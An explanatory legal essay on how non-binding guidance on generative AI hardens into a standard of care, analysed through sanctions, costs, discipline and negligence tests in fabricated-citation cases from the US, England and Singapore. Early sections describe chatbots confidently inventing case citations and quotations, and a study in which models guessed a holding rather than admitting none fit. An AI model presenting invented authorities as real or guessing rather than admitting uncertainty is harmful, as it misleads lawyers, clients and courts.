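# How non-binding AI guidance becomes a professional standard of care

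## The guidance, the fabricated citations and the legal tests

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound in response to a typed request. Lawyers began using it for research and drafting soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. From 2023, bar associations, regulators, government ministries and courts published advice on how to do so without harming clients or misleading judges. Most of it is guidance, meaning advice on how professionals should act that is not issued as binding law. Judges, disciplinary bodies and litigants still cite it when they argue about whether a lawyer fell short, so it can come to decide, in practice, what counts as a breach. This process is called hardening. It is clearest in disputes over fabricated citations, which are references to cases, quotations or holdings that do not exist. They usually reach a court because somebody copied them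 from an AI tool without checking.

In March 2026, the Singapore High Court judge Mohan (2026) wrote in *Tan Hai Peng Micheal v Tan Cheong Joo* that a lawyer who lets fictitious cases into a submission risks contravening the profession's conduct rules, the court's practice directions and a registrar's circular on AI. The circular is titled *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users*, and people cannot ordinarily contravene a guide.

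How much force non-binding guidance can acquire depends on the legal test. A judge deciding whether to fine a lawyer and a tribunal deciding whether to suspend one must make different findings, and a client suing for damages must prove something different again. These tests are older than AI, and some leave more room than others for guidance to influence the outcome.

### Why chatbots cite cases that do not exist

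A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It responds to a prompt by adding words that are likely to come next. It can't look anything up unless its makers have connected it to a search tool. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the leading English judgment on lawyers' misuse of these tools, Dame Victoria Sharp attributed the false output to how the tools are designed to operate.

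Legal citations are easy for AI models to hallucinate, meaning to produce confidently with no basis in fact, because their form is so regular. An American citation has two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of them can produce a new one that looks perfect, and only checking the volume will show that a different case is on that page.

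Legal research companies now sell tools that retrieve documents before they write, which reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites one evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so on 58% or more. Both evaluations are from 2024, and the tools have changed since. Demir also relies on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that models keep guessing because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

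Demir's own experiment applies the argument to law. Each of its 5,314 questions asks a model to pick the holding (the point a court decided) for which another court had cited a case. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of them and added a "none of these" option. Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. They were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the range is probably a poor guide to the strongest systems.

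### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made fabricated citations famous, was a minor injury claim. According to Judge Castel's sanctions opinion (2023), Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline moved the suit to federal court and in January 2023 asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel.

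Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only practised in state courts and had no right to appear in the federal one, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for the claim. He then asked several times for cases, and it produced them. LoDuca read the result for style, did not look up any of the authorities it cited, and filed it on 1 March.

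Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it to Schwartz, who read it and did nothing. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was going away. On 25 April he filed extracts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", opens as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight to New York. Its citation belonged to an unrelated case. Schwartz had searched for the Varghese case, failed to find it, and said nothing. The court learned the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned.

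On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Much of the opinion concerns the cover-up, and Castel remarked that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The opinion cites no AI guidance and rests on decades-old rules about signing court papers.

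The guidance came afterwards, and some of it was about this case. In October 2023 the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, recounted the American sanctions order in a blog post advising barristers. In June 2025 Sharp wrote in *Ayinde* that there was no shortage of professional guidance, and she quoted the post as part of the English court's reasoning.

### How many cases there are

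Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of these cases in April 2025. He writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, and does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. By May 2026 it was 1,455. Demir counted 2,203 matters in October, 1,264 of them from 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave the total as 2,334 on 23 November.

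The number of new cases per quarter may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which at the same pace would come to about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable, because the database depends on referrals and searches and probably picks up recent decisions late. Demir doubts that newer models have fixed the problem, and cites a study that found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model Demir names from the study, GPT-5.1, is well behind what lawyers can use today, so Charlotin and Demir may each be right about the period they describe.

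The kinds of errors are also changing. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Jennifer Elrod, chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) that the problem now often involves false quotations from real cases. A search for the case name will not reveal that a quotation is false.

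Only lawyers answer to professional standards, and they are a minority in these counts. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions worldwide involve people representing themselves. For Britain, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributing 64% to people without a lawyer (a category that includes lawyers acting for themselves), 18% to lawyers or law firms, and the rest to mixed or unclear cases. Elrod found 239 cases involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database in February 2026. The evidence on how advice becomes a professional standard therefore comes from some hundreds of decisions, far fewer than the headline totals suggest.

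### Who issues the documents, and which of them bind

An ethics opinion is a bar association's published reading of how existing conduct rules apply to a given practice. The best known on AI is Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA), dated 29 July 2024. *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, by Browning and Brescia, reprints it alongside opinions from Florida, Texas and New York City. The ABA committee wrote that the opinion "offers general guidance", and it cannot bind lawyers on its own. The ABA is a voluntary association, its Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind a lawyer only where a state has adopted them, and the opinion only interprets those rules. State and city opinions interpret the rules that do bind lawyers in their jurisdictions, but they are usually advisory too.

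Regulators have also published guidance, which is more threatening because the same body can prosecute. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warned in a *Risk Outlook* report of 20 November 2023 that language models can give "highly plausible but incorrect results". The report is not a rule, so a prosecutor would have to charge a breach of the SRA's Code of Conduct, which contains solicitors' obligations. The Bar Council represents barristers but does not regulate them, and it has no power to find them incompetent or negligent. It nevertheless told them in a January 2024 document, in a passage that Sharp quotes, that misleading the court by accident "would still be considered incompetent and grossly negligent".

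Ministries issue such guidance less often. Singapore's Ministry of Law consulted on a draft guide for the legal sector in September 2025. The guide advises law firms and creates no offences or penalties. The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance in December 2023, and updated it in April 2025, to help judges with their own use of AI. It places no obligation on lawyers, but Sharp wrote that its contents were as relevant to lawyers as to judges, and cited it to support the proposition that legal representatives must ensure that what they put before the court is accurate.

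A practice direction is a court's instruction on how proceedings before it are run, and it often binds. Courts also issue them as practice notes, circulars or standing orders, such as Singapore's Registrar's Circular No 1 of 2024. Mohan reports that the circular raises no objection to AI as such, but warns that a lawyer who cites a fictitious AI-generated authority may have to pay costs personally. The Chief Justice of the Federal Court of Australia was less firm in a notice to the profession, writing only that the court "expects" responsible use, and disclosure where a judge or registrar requires it. A document's wording and its issuer's powers are better guides to its force than its label.

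Nearly all of this material is based on professional conduct rules, which are binding and can lead to discipline if breached. Most guidance is presented as an explanation of what those rules already require.

### Sanctions

A sanctions order is a court order penalising a lawyer or party for conduct in a case. In US federal trial courts, the power to make one comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal contentions are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A fake opinion is not existing law, as Castel wrote, so a brief that depends on one violates the rule unless the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable.

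The procedure and the legal test under Rule 11 depend on who raises the matter. An opponent must serve the motion for sanctions on the lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent may not file the motion. Otherwise, the court can impose sanctions for conduct that was objectively unreasonable, whatever the lawyer believed. When a judge acts without a motion, the lawyer does not get the 21 days, but the test for sanctions is stricter. In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the judge must find that the lawyer acted in subjective bad faith.

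Castel took the second route. He wrote that poor and sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable. But Schwartz acted in bad faith because he knew facts that made it highly probable that the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge. LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without making any inquiry.

Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so in *Fletcher* Elrod relied on an appellate rule on conduct unbecoming a member of the bar and on the court's inherent power over abuse of its process, and ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. The lawyer's reply brief had contained 16 fabricated quotations, and the court found her evasive about how they got there. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, it certainly no longer was. Advice can help define a reasonable inquiry without anyone declaring it binding, because what is reasonable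 depends on what a lawyer ought to know about the tool, and published warnings are good evidence of that.

England has no equivalent of the 21-day period. A court there can order a lawyer to pay costs that the lawyer's own conduct wasted, and the governing decision is the Court of Appeal's *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994). The judge takes three stages in order:

1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
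2. If so, did that conduct cause a party to incur unnecessary costs?
3. If so, is it just in all the circumstances to order the lawyer to compensate that party for some or all of them?

The first stage defines improper, unreasonable and negligent conduct separately. Conduct is improper if it is a significant breach of a substantial duty in a professional code. In the passage that Mohan quotes, it is also improper if the "consensus of professional (including judicial) opinion" would consider it improper, whether or not it breaks the letter of any code. Conduct is unreasonable if it has no reasonable explanation. Negligence here means failing to show the competence fairly expected of an ordinary practitioner. The court insisted, in a passage that *Guidance for Wasted Costs Orders* reproduces, that an applicant must prove no less than in an ordinary negligence action.

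The definition of impropriety is the most relevant one to how guidance hardens into a standard, because it refers to a consensus of professional opinion. That consensus can be looked up, and bar council notes, regulators' reports and judicial guidance that all give the same warning are about as good a record of it as a judge will find.

The later stages limit the jurisdiction. The Law Gazette stresses that a court has no power to make the order without a causal link between the conduct and the waste. The Court of Appeal was also worried about the remedy itself. It had heard of one application that had already taken seven days and was perhaps half finished, although the hearing of the original dispute had lasted only five. It said that fear of having to pay the other side's costs should not deter lawyers from pressing a client's case. Singapore's courts apply the same three stages, and Mohan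 went through them even though the lawyers had agreed to pay.

### Contempt and discipline

Contempt of court is deliberate interference with the administration of justice, punishable in England by up to two years in prison. Sharp wrote in *Ayinde* that the mental element requires the person to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true. Negligence is not enough, so guidance cannot turn an honest mistake into contempt, though wide publicity for the risk makes a claim of honest belief harder to credit.

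Discipline turns on breach of a conduct rule, so the outcome depends heavily on which rule the regulator picks. Some rules require a guilty state of mind. English barristers must not "knowingly or recklessly" mislead the court, and New York's Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law or leave an earlier one uncorrected. Other rules do not mention the lawyer's state of mind. Barristers must provide a competent standard of work, and solicitors a competent service. Solicitors also remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf, which clearly applies to a draft from a paralegal or trainee. Sharp concluded that a lawyer who places false citations before the court is likely to have breached one or more of these rules, and that referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate. Referral does not itself establish misconduct, however. In *Ridehalgh* the Court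 of Appeal noted that a disciplinary order against a solicitor, unlike a wasted costs order, requires serious professional misconduct for which the solicitor is personally to blame.

### Negligence

Sanctions and discipline protect courts and the public, while negligence law protects the client, who is usually the only one entitled to sue. To win, the client must show that the lawyer fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and care the law requires of a professional, and that this failure caused a loss. *Ridehalgh* describes English advocates' immunity from such claims over their work in court, but the House of Lords abolished that immunity in 2000.

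The English standard comes from two medical cases. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he acts in line with a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Courts have since applied this test to other professions. *Bolam* alone would let a profession set its own standard, but in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) the House of Lords held that a judge may reject the professional opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

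One of the authorities behind *Bolitho* concerned solicitors in Hong Kong, who habitually handed over a buyer's money in exchange for the seller's solicitor's promise to deliver the title documents later. One seller's solicitor absconded with the money. The Privy Council found the buyer's side negligent, although almost all local solicitors worked that way, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. The same reasoning would apply to a defence that everyone at the firm trusted the chatbot.

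Under these cases, a client can cite guidance to show that no responsible body of lawyers relies on unchecked AI output, and a lawyer who followed the guidance exactly can cite it as evidence of accepted practice.

American courts ask what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done. Section 52 of the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers* describes this standard as the competence and diligence that lawyers normally exercise in similar circumstances. The *Restatement* is a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work courts often adopt. Under section 52, proof that a lawyer broke a conduct rule does not by itself give the client a claim, and it does not exclude other evidence of the standard of care. A jury or judge may, however, consider the rule as an aid to understanding the standard if it was meant to protect people in the client's position and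 its content is relevant to the claim.

Paragraph 20 of the introductory Scope section of the ABA's Model Rules states that a violation should not itself create a cause of action or any presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, and that the rules are not designed as a basis for civil liability. But the paragraph adds that, since the rules establish standards of conduct, a violation may be evidence of breach of the applicable standard.

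An American ethics opinion can therefore enter a malpractice trial indirectly. The ethics committee reads a conduct rule as requiring lawyers to check AI output. The rule is admissible as an aid to determining the standard of care, and an expert witness uses the opinion to explain the rule. At each step, a party can object that the text was only advice or that the rule was never meant to create liability. The court decides whether the objection succeeds, and state courts vary in how much use of conduct rules they allow.

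### One invented case, test by test

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites eight cases, seven of which she has read. The eighth does not exist. A chatbot supplied it late in the drafting, and she honestly believed it was real. One of the seven real cases supports the same point. Opposing counsel spends four hours looking for the eighth case and then writes to her. Within a week she withdraws the citation and apologises to the court.

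In a federal court in New York, Rule 11 bars the opponent from filing the sanctions motion because the lawyer corrected her brief within the 21 days, even though citing a case without reading it is hardly a reasonable inquiry. The judge could still impose sanctions without a motion but would need to find bad faith. The lawyer checked most of her authorities and admitted the error quickly, which looks much more like what Judge Castel called sloppy research than like LoDuca's refusal to look at anything. A severe judge might consider the unread case by itself and find that she made no inquiry into it, but that would stretch the bad faith requirement considerably.

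In London the same facts could cost her money. Citing a case she had not looked up is negligent and, given all the published warnings, probably improper too. Her mistake wasted four hours of work. The remaining question is whether an order would be just, and her candour and the small sum help her here, since a contested hearing could easily cost more than the four hours did. In the Singapore case, which involved two invented authorities and slow, incomplete explanations, the claimants suggested $1,500 to $1,600, and Mohan refused the lawyers' request to settle it privately. If opposing counsel's software had flagged her fake citation in seconds, there would be almost no waste to compensate, and the application would fail for lack of causation however careless she had been.

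She is not in contempt, because she believed the case was real. In disciplinary proceedings she could defend herself well against a charge of knowingly misleading the court, but poorly against a charge of incompetence. An English judge following Sharp would probably refer her to the regulator even if she apologised, because *Ayinde* treats public criticism alone as insufficient unless the circumstances are exceptional. The regulator would then have to decide whether one unread case out of eight is serious enough to be misconduct.

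Her client may have no claim, even though she almost certainly fell below the standard of care. It is hard to imagine a responsible body of lawyers approving of citing cases nobody has read, and if one did, *Bolitho* would let the judge disregard it. But a genuine authority supported the same point, so the court had what it needed, and unless the episode harmed the client in some way, there is no loss to recover.

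Small changes in the facts can change one of these answers without changing the others. If the invented case was the only support for a point the client lost, and a competent search would have found a real authority that won it, the negligence claim becomes strong, but the lawyer's position on contempt does not change. If instead she reads opposing counsel's letter, searches for the case, finds nothing and relies on it at the hearing anyway, the client's claim is no stronger than before. But she no longer honestly believes the case is real, so she loses her defence to contempt, to a finding of bad faith under Rule 11 and to a charge of knowingly misleading the court.

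## How courts use guidance in sanctions orders

The definition of hardening is demanding because the guidance itself must decide what counts as a breach. Judges quote plenty of material that decides nothing. The orders discussed below cite news reports, a law dictionary and speeches by other judges, and a judgment can cite a bar association's note in the same way. A lawyer cannot conclude from such a citation alone that departing from the note is now a breach.

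A better way to find out is to strike the guidance out. Delete every reference to it from the judgment, leave the conduct rules, the court rules, the earlier decisions and the findings of fact, and ask whether the result still stands. If it does, the guidance has not hardened in that case, however much space the judge gave it. What to look for depends on what the judge used the guidance for, and there are four possibilities:

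1. It can show that the lawyer knew, or should have known, of the risk. With the published warning gone, does anything else in the case show the same? Since *Mata* made the newspapers in 2023, something usually does.
2. It can restate an existing duty. A judge may quote guidance because it expresses neatly what a binding rule already demands. The result always survives, because the rule remains.
3. It can supply a specific step that the lawyer had to take. The binding rule demands something general, such as competence, and the judge takes the detail from the guidance. Would the judge have demanded that step from the rule alone? If not, the guidance has hardened in the fullest sense.
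4. It can justify a heavier penalty. The lawyer is liable anyway, but the judge treats the warnings as an aggravating factor. Here the finding of breach survives, and the thing to check is whether the sum or the referral to a regulator would have been the same.

The test can mislead because judges often give several reasons for a sanction, each of which would have been enough. Removing any one of them would not change the result, but that does not mean none of them counted. Later courts also follow the law in a judgment, so a passage about guidance that made no difference to the lawyer before the judge may matter a great deal to the next one. The test therefore needs to be applied to the legal proposition as well as to the result.

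### *Ayinde v Haringey*

In *Ayinde*, decided on 6 June 2025, Sharp quoted from four pieces of guidance, more than any other judge discussed here. She and Mr Justice Johnson heard two cases under the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedure and enforce lawyers' duties to it. Seven paragraphs of the judgment cover the Bar Council's document, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Risk Outlook* report, the Bar Standards Board's blog post and the judiciary's guidance for judges.

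The passages make much the same point. The Bar Council told barristers to check the output of language models and maintain proper procedures for doing so, and warned that they could face disciplinary proceedings and negligence claims. The Bar Standards Board wrote that lawyers' core duties make them responsible for their research and arguments, including when they use AI.

Sharp stated the duty to check before she turned to these guidance documents. She treated it as the same responsibility a lawyer has when relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. After the guidance, she set out the binding rules for barristers and solicitors. She concluded that a lawyer who cites false cases is likely to be in breach of the "regulatory requirements", which in context means the binding rules.

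She also listed the factors that are likely to shape a court's response:

- the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards
- how the false material came to be before the court
- whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation
- what the lawyer did to mitigate the damage
- the time and expense that the other parties incurred, and the court's own resources
- the effect on the underlying litigation
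- the overriding objective of dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost

None of the listed factors mentions guidance. A judge could consider it under the first or second factor, but a lawyer who had read and ignored a Bar Council document would start from roughly the same position as one who had never opened it.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde was seeking interim housing from the London Borough of Haringey. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was a pupil, or trainee. Her grounds cited five cases that do not exist and misstated the Housing Act by describing a council's power as a duty. When the council's solicitor complained, the law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, which described the problem as citation errors that the lawyers could correct later. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs.

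Sharp's court then had to consider contempt. Forey denied using AI to prepare the grounds but gave the court no coherent explanation. In the court's view, either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and falsely denied it in a witness statement. Both would be contempt, so the threshold for starting proceedings was met. But the court decided against proceedings because some of the factual disputes were unsuitable for a summary procedure and there were open questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. She had also already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator, was extremely junior, and was in difficult circumstances at work and at home. The court referred her to the Bar Standards Board again and warned that its leniency was not a precedent. It referred Victor Amadigwe, the law centre's solicitor, to the Solicitors Regulation Authority because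 his response to the council's letters had been inadequate, and found the paralegal who had worked for him blameless.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The client had done legal research with publicly available AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, submitted it to the court without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. The court accepted that Hussain had not realised the cases were fake, which ruled out contempt, and referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the draft material and advised against making the application.

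All of these outcomes would stand without the guidance. Forey's position depended on whether she had told the truth. Hussain's failure was to trust his client's research, and it would have been the same if the client had copied the cases from an old textbook. Even where Sharp wrote that the risks of AI research are now well known, the footnote cites an appendix of decided cases rather than the guidance.

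Her closing remarks are harder to classify because she treats the guidance partly as advice and partly as instruction. She wrote that the two cases showed that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient", which concedes that advice had failed to change behaviour. She sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, inviting them to consider further steps urgently. But she also wrote that more was needed "to ensure that the guidance is followed", which is how one speaks of instructions. She added that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures, and that courts in future Hamid hearings would inquire whether they had done so. The conduct rules she cites don't specify these measures. A judge assessing a firm's AI policy will probably compare it with published guidance, and the guidance could then define the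 measures required.

### Singapore's court guide

In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025), the Singapore High Court went much further than *Ayinde* in relying on guidance. The claimants' lawyer had cited an invented case to argue that occasional loans between acquaintances are not moneylending. The case was missing from the bundle of authorities (the file of cited cases that each side gives the court), and the defendant's lawyer could not find it. The claimants' lawyer filed amended submissions without permission and told the court that he was correcting typographical errors. He did not admit that the case was invented until the court pressed him at the hearing, and he admitted nine days later that it had come from an AI app. By then he was calling it a "placeholder" and attributing its use to a junior colleague.

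Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing applied the three stages of *Ridehalgh*. The assistant registrar held that, when a lawyer has cited a fake authority generated by AI, a court *should* consider the standard of conduct in the courts' guide on generative AI to decide whether the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently. The court *may* also consider the practice directions and the professional conduct rules where appropriate. This order of priority is strange because the practice directions and conduct rules are binding, and paragraph 3 of the guide leaves existing duties unchanged.

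The court found impropriety on three grounds. By failing to check the citation, the lawyer did not comply with the guide and abused the court's process. His incomplete bundle breached a practice direction and an express order to exhibit every cited authority. The assistant registrar considered his lack of candour the gravest concern. The court ordered him to pay S$800 personally and had both sides' lawyers send their clients a copy of its directions. Even without the guide, the broken order and the evasions would have been more than enough to support that sum.

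*Tajudin* was the first reported Singapore decision on a lawyer's fabricated citation, and it makes the guide the starting point for later decisions. The assistant registrar declined to say whether the lawyer had broken any conduct rule, because a costs hearing is not a disciplinary inquiry. Suppose the next lawyer exhibits every case he can find, is candid, and did make a check of sorts by asking a second chatbot whether the first one's cases were real, which it confirmed. He could try to argue that this met a general duty of competence, but he would have very little to argue under paragraph 5 of the guide, which says a lawyer cannot use one generative AI tool to confirm the output of another. If a court penalised him on that basis, the guide would have supplied the required step, and the result could well be different without it. None of the lawyers in the orders discussed here had made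 even that check, so the point remains untested.

This guide was arguably never really advice. The courts issued it through registrars' circulars, and it permits lawyers to use generative AI for court documents "provided that this Guide is complied with". Lawyers who don't comply risk personal costs orders. It looks optional mainly because its title calls it a guide. On this reading, the Singapore court was enforcing something close to a practice direction, so treating it as a standard was a small step. That seems to me largely right about the guide's origin, but it does not explain why the assistant registrar gave the guide priority over texts that are undoubtedly binding.

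The Singapore High Court cited the same guide, calling it the "AI Circular", in *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (2026). The defendants' lawyer, Goh Peck San, had hired another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, to research and draft the closing submissions. A paralegal who later left Sidhu's firm wrote the first draft, and neither solicitor noticed that two of the cases did not exist. One combined a real case name with a real but unrelated citation, and the other was entirely made up. Both concerned the central issue of who had to prove that the lender was exempt from the moneylending law, on which Mohan had asked for submissions.

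Mohan ordered each solicitor to pay S$5,000, far more than the claimants had suggested. He refused to let Sidhu pay Goh's share, and barred both from passing any of the S$5,000 payments on to their clients. He cited the importance of the issue and the need for deterrence as reasons for the higher sum, and did not mention the circular at that point.

He did use the circular elsewhere, listing it first among the texts that a lawyer risks contravening, ahead of the practice directions and the conduct rules. He also used it as secondary support for his power to make the order. *Tajudin* had already established that citing fictitious cases is sanctionable, and Mohan wrote that the circular reflects the same position. He warned that lawyers who face discipline in future cannot plead ignorance, because the consequences are "all clearly spelt out in the AI Circular".

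The costs order would stand without the guidance. Goh and Sidhu never confirmed whether an AI tool had produced the fake cases. Mohan thought one most likely had, but held that this was immaterial, whereas the circular covers only AI. He also held that lawyers who don't verify AI output are responsible whether or not they knew that the tools hallucinate. If that knowledge is irrelevant to costs, a published warning doesn't add to a lawyer's liability for them. It could still matter in a disciplinary case, where the lawyer's state of mind often counts.

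Neither judgment cites the Ministry of Law's guide, which came out in draft only in the month the court decided *Tajudin*. A judgment that relied on the guide would be better evidence than these two that non-binding guidance is hardening into a standard of care, because a ministry does not run the courts.

### Illinois and New York

American judges can draw on bar associations' ethics opinions as well as the courts' own policies, and the Illinois Appellate Court used one of each in *In re Baby Boy* (2025). William Panichi, the appointed lawyer for a mother appealing the loss of her parental rights, cited eight nonexistent cases. He admitted that he had used AI to draft the briefs and had checked none of the citations, but maintained that two of the eight cases were real and correctly cited and a third was real but miscited. The court found that he had simply looked for existing cases with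 similar names.

The court quoted the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on the risk of hallucination and the duty to review AI output before filing it. It cited the opinion again when considering the state's conduct rule on competence. An official comment on that rule advises lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and the opinion narrows this to a reasonable understanding of the particular AI tool. The court found that Panichi had failed to maintain his competence because he had not educated himself about hallucinations. It also found that he had not complied with the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, in force since January 2025, which requires lawyers to thoroughly review AI-generated content.

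The court sanctioned Panichi under Illinois Supreme Court Rule 375, which covers frivolous appeals and wilful failure to comply with the appeal rules. His briefs breached the rule that a brief must cite the authorities it relies on, and the court held that filing AI drafts unchecked was at least "inexcusable carelessness", which it counted as wilful. It noted that he knew the rules on briefs and the conduct rules on competence and honesty, but did not ask whether he knew of Opinion 512 or the AI policy. The appeal was also frivolous in part, because no reasonable lawyer would have brought it on invented law. The court ordered Panichi to repay the $6,925.62 that the county had paid him and fined him $1,000.

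Both grounds for the sanction would stand without Opinion 512 and the policy. The opinion did help the court define competence, which is how guidance comes to supply a required step, but the court could have drawn most of that definition from the comment on the rule.

The New York Appellate Division's *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026) is a useful comparison because it cites no ethics opinion or court policy on AI. Jean LeTennier was fighting a foreclosure, and his lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. When the bank asked for sanctions, the lawyer opposed the request with more fake cases. The court found at least 23 across five filings, more than half of them cited after the bank's warning. At the hearing, the lawyer estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate.

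The judges relied on a New York court rule against frivolous conduct, which lets courts sanction arguments completely without legal merit, and on the conduct rule against knowingly making false statements to a court. They surveyed other American cases, where responses ranged from a warning to $31,100, and identified factors that seemed to explain the differences: the number of fake cases, fake quotations, persistence after notice, admission, remorse and the effect on the case. They ordered the lawyer to pay $5,000 for misusing AI and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and LeTennier to pay $2,500 himself. So New York, without any AI guidance, imposed a larger fine than Illinois did with two advisory texts. The conduct was worse in New York and the Illinois lawyer also lost his fee, so the figures cannot prove much, but nothing in them suggests that citing guidance makes a penalty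 heavier.

Guidance played a larger role in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), though on a question about copying. The case was before the New York Supreme Court, Suffolk County, a trial court. A lawyer defending an architect after a house collapsed had copied large parts of another lawyer's brief from an unrelated case, including its nonexistent authorities. She denied using AI, but Judge Linda Kevins did not believe her. One charge was that the unattributed copying breached Rule 8.4, which forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation.

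Rule 8.4 does not mention plagiarism, so Kevins turned to a 2018 opinion from the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee, issued before chatbots of this kind existed. According to the committee, copying without attribution in a court filing is not deceptive in itself, because readers value a brief for its persuasiveness and not its originality. It becomes a breach if the lawyer intends to deceive. Kevins was not convinced that the lawyer had intended to deceive and found no breach of Rule 8.4, though she sanctioned the lawyer's conduct under other provisions. Without the 2018 opinion, the finding would look much less secure, since a judge could easily regard passing off someone else's brief as misrepresentation. Of these orders, this one comes closest to relying on an advisory text to decide what counts as a breach, and the result favoured the lawyer.

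### The argument that existing rules do all the work

The opposing view is that courts already had the rules they needed, and that guidance does not change the results those rules produce. Elrod stated this view most authoritatively in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, writing that although generative AI may be new, "the rules we have are well equipped to handle these types of cases". Her court had considered a special certification rule for AI and dropped it, partly because many commenters thought existing rules covered the problem.

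The facts of the case support that argument. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, was appealing on behalf of a colleague whom a trial judge had sanctioned for bringing a claim without proper investigation. Besides the 16 fabricated quotations, the court listed five other serious misstatements of law or fact in her reply brief. Many of the invented quotations were about when courts may impose sanctions. When asked to explain, Hersh said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. She acknowledged using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and they did not believe her claim that it had only helped organise her arguments.

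The court based the $2,500 sanction entirely on powers that predate generative AI, and Elrod wrote that it would probably have imposed less if Hersh had accepted responsibility. To support her statement that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, she cited news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and appeals from judges. The only guidance she mentioned was a notice on the court's own website reminding lawyers to review their filings, and she used it only to explain why the court had not adopted a new rule.

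Other sources also support her view. Even in *Tajudin*, the assistant registrar wrote that the safeguard of checking was not novel and had always been fundamental to the legal system. Kevins cited a December 2025 report in which an advisory committee of the New York courts concluded that existing rules were sufficient for fabricated citations. The bar associations take the same view. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, a New York State Bar Association article that discusses *LeTennier*, says of the duty to confirm authorities, "The obligation is not new".

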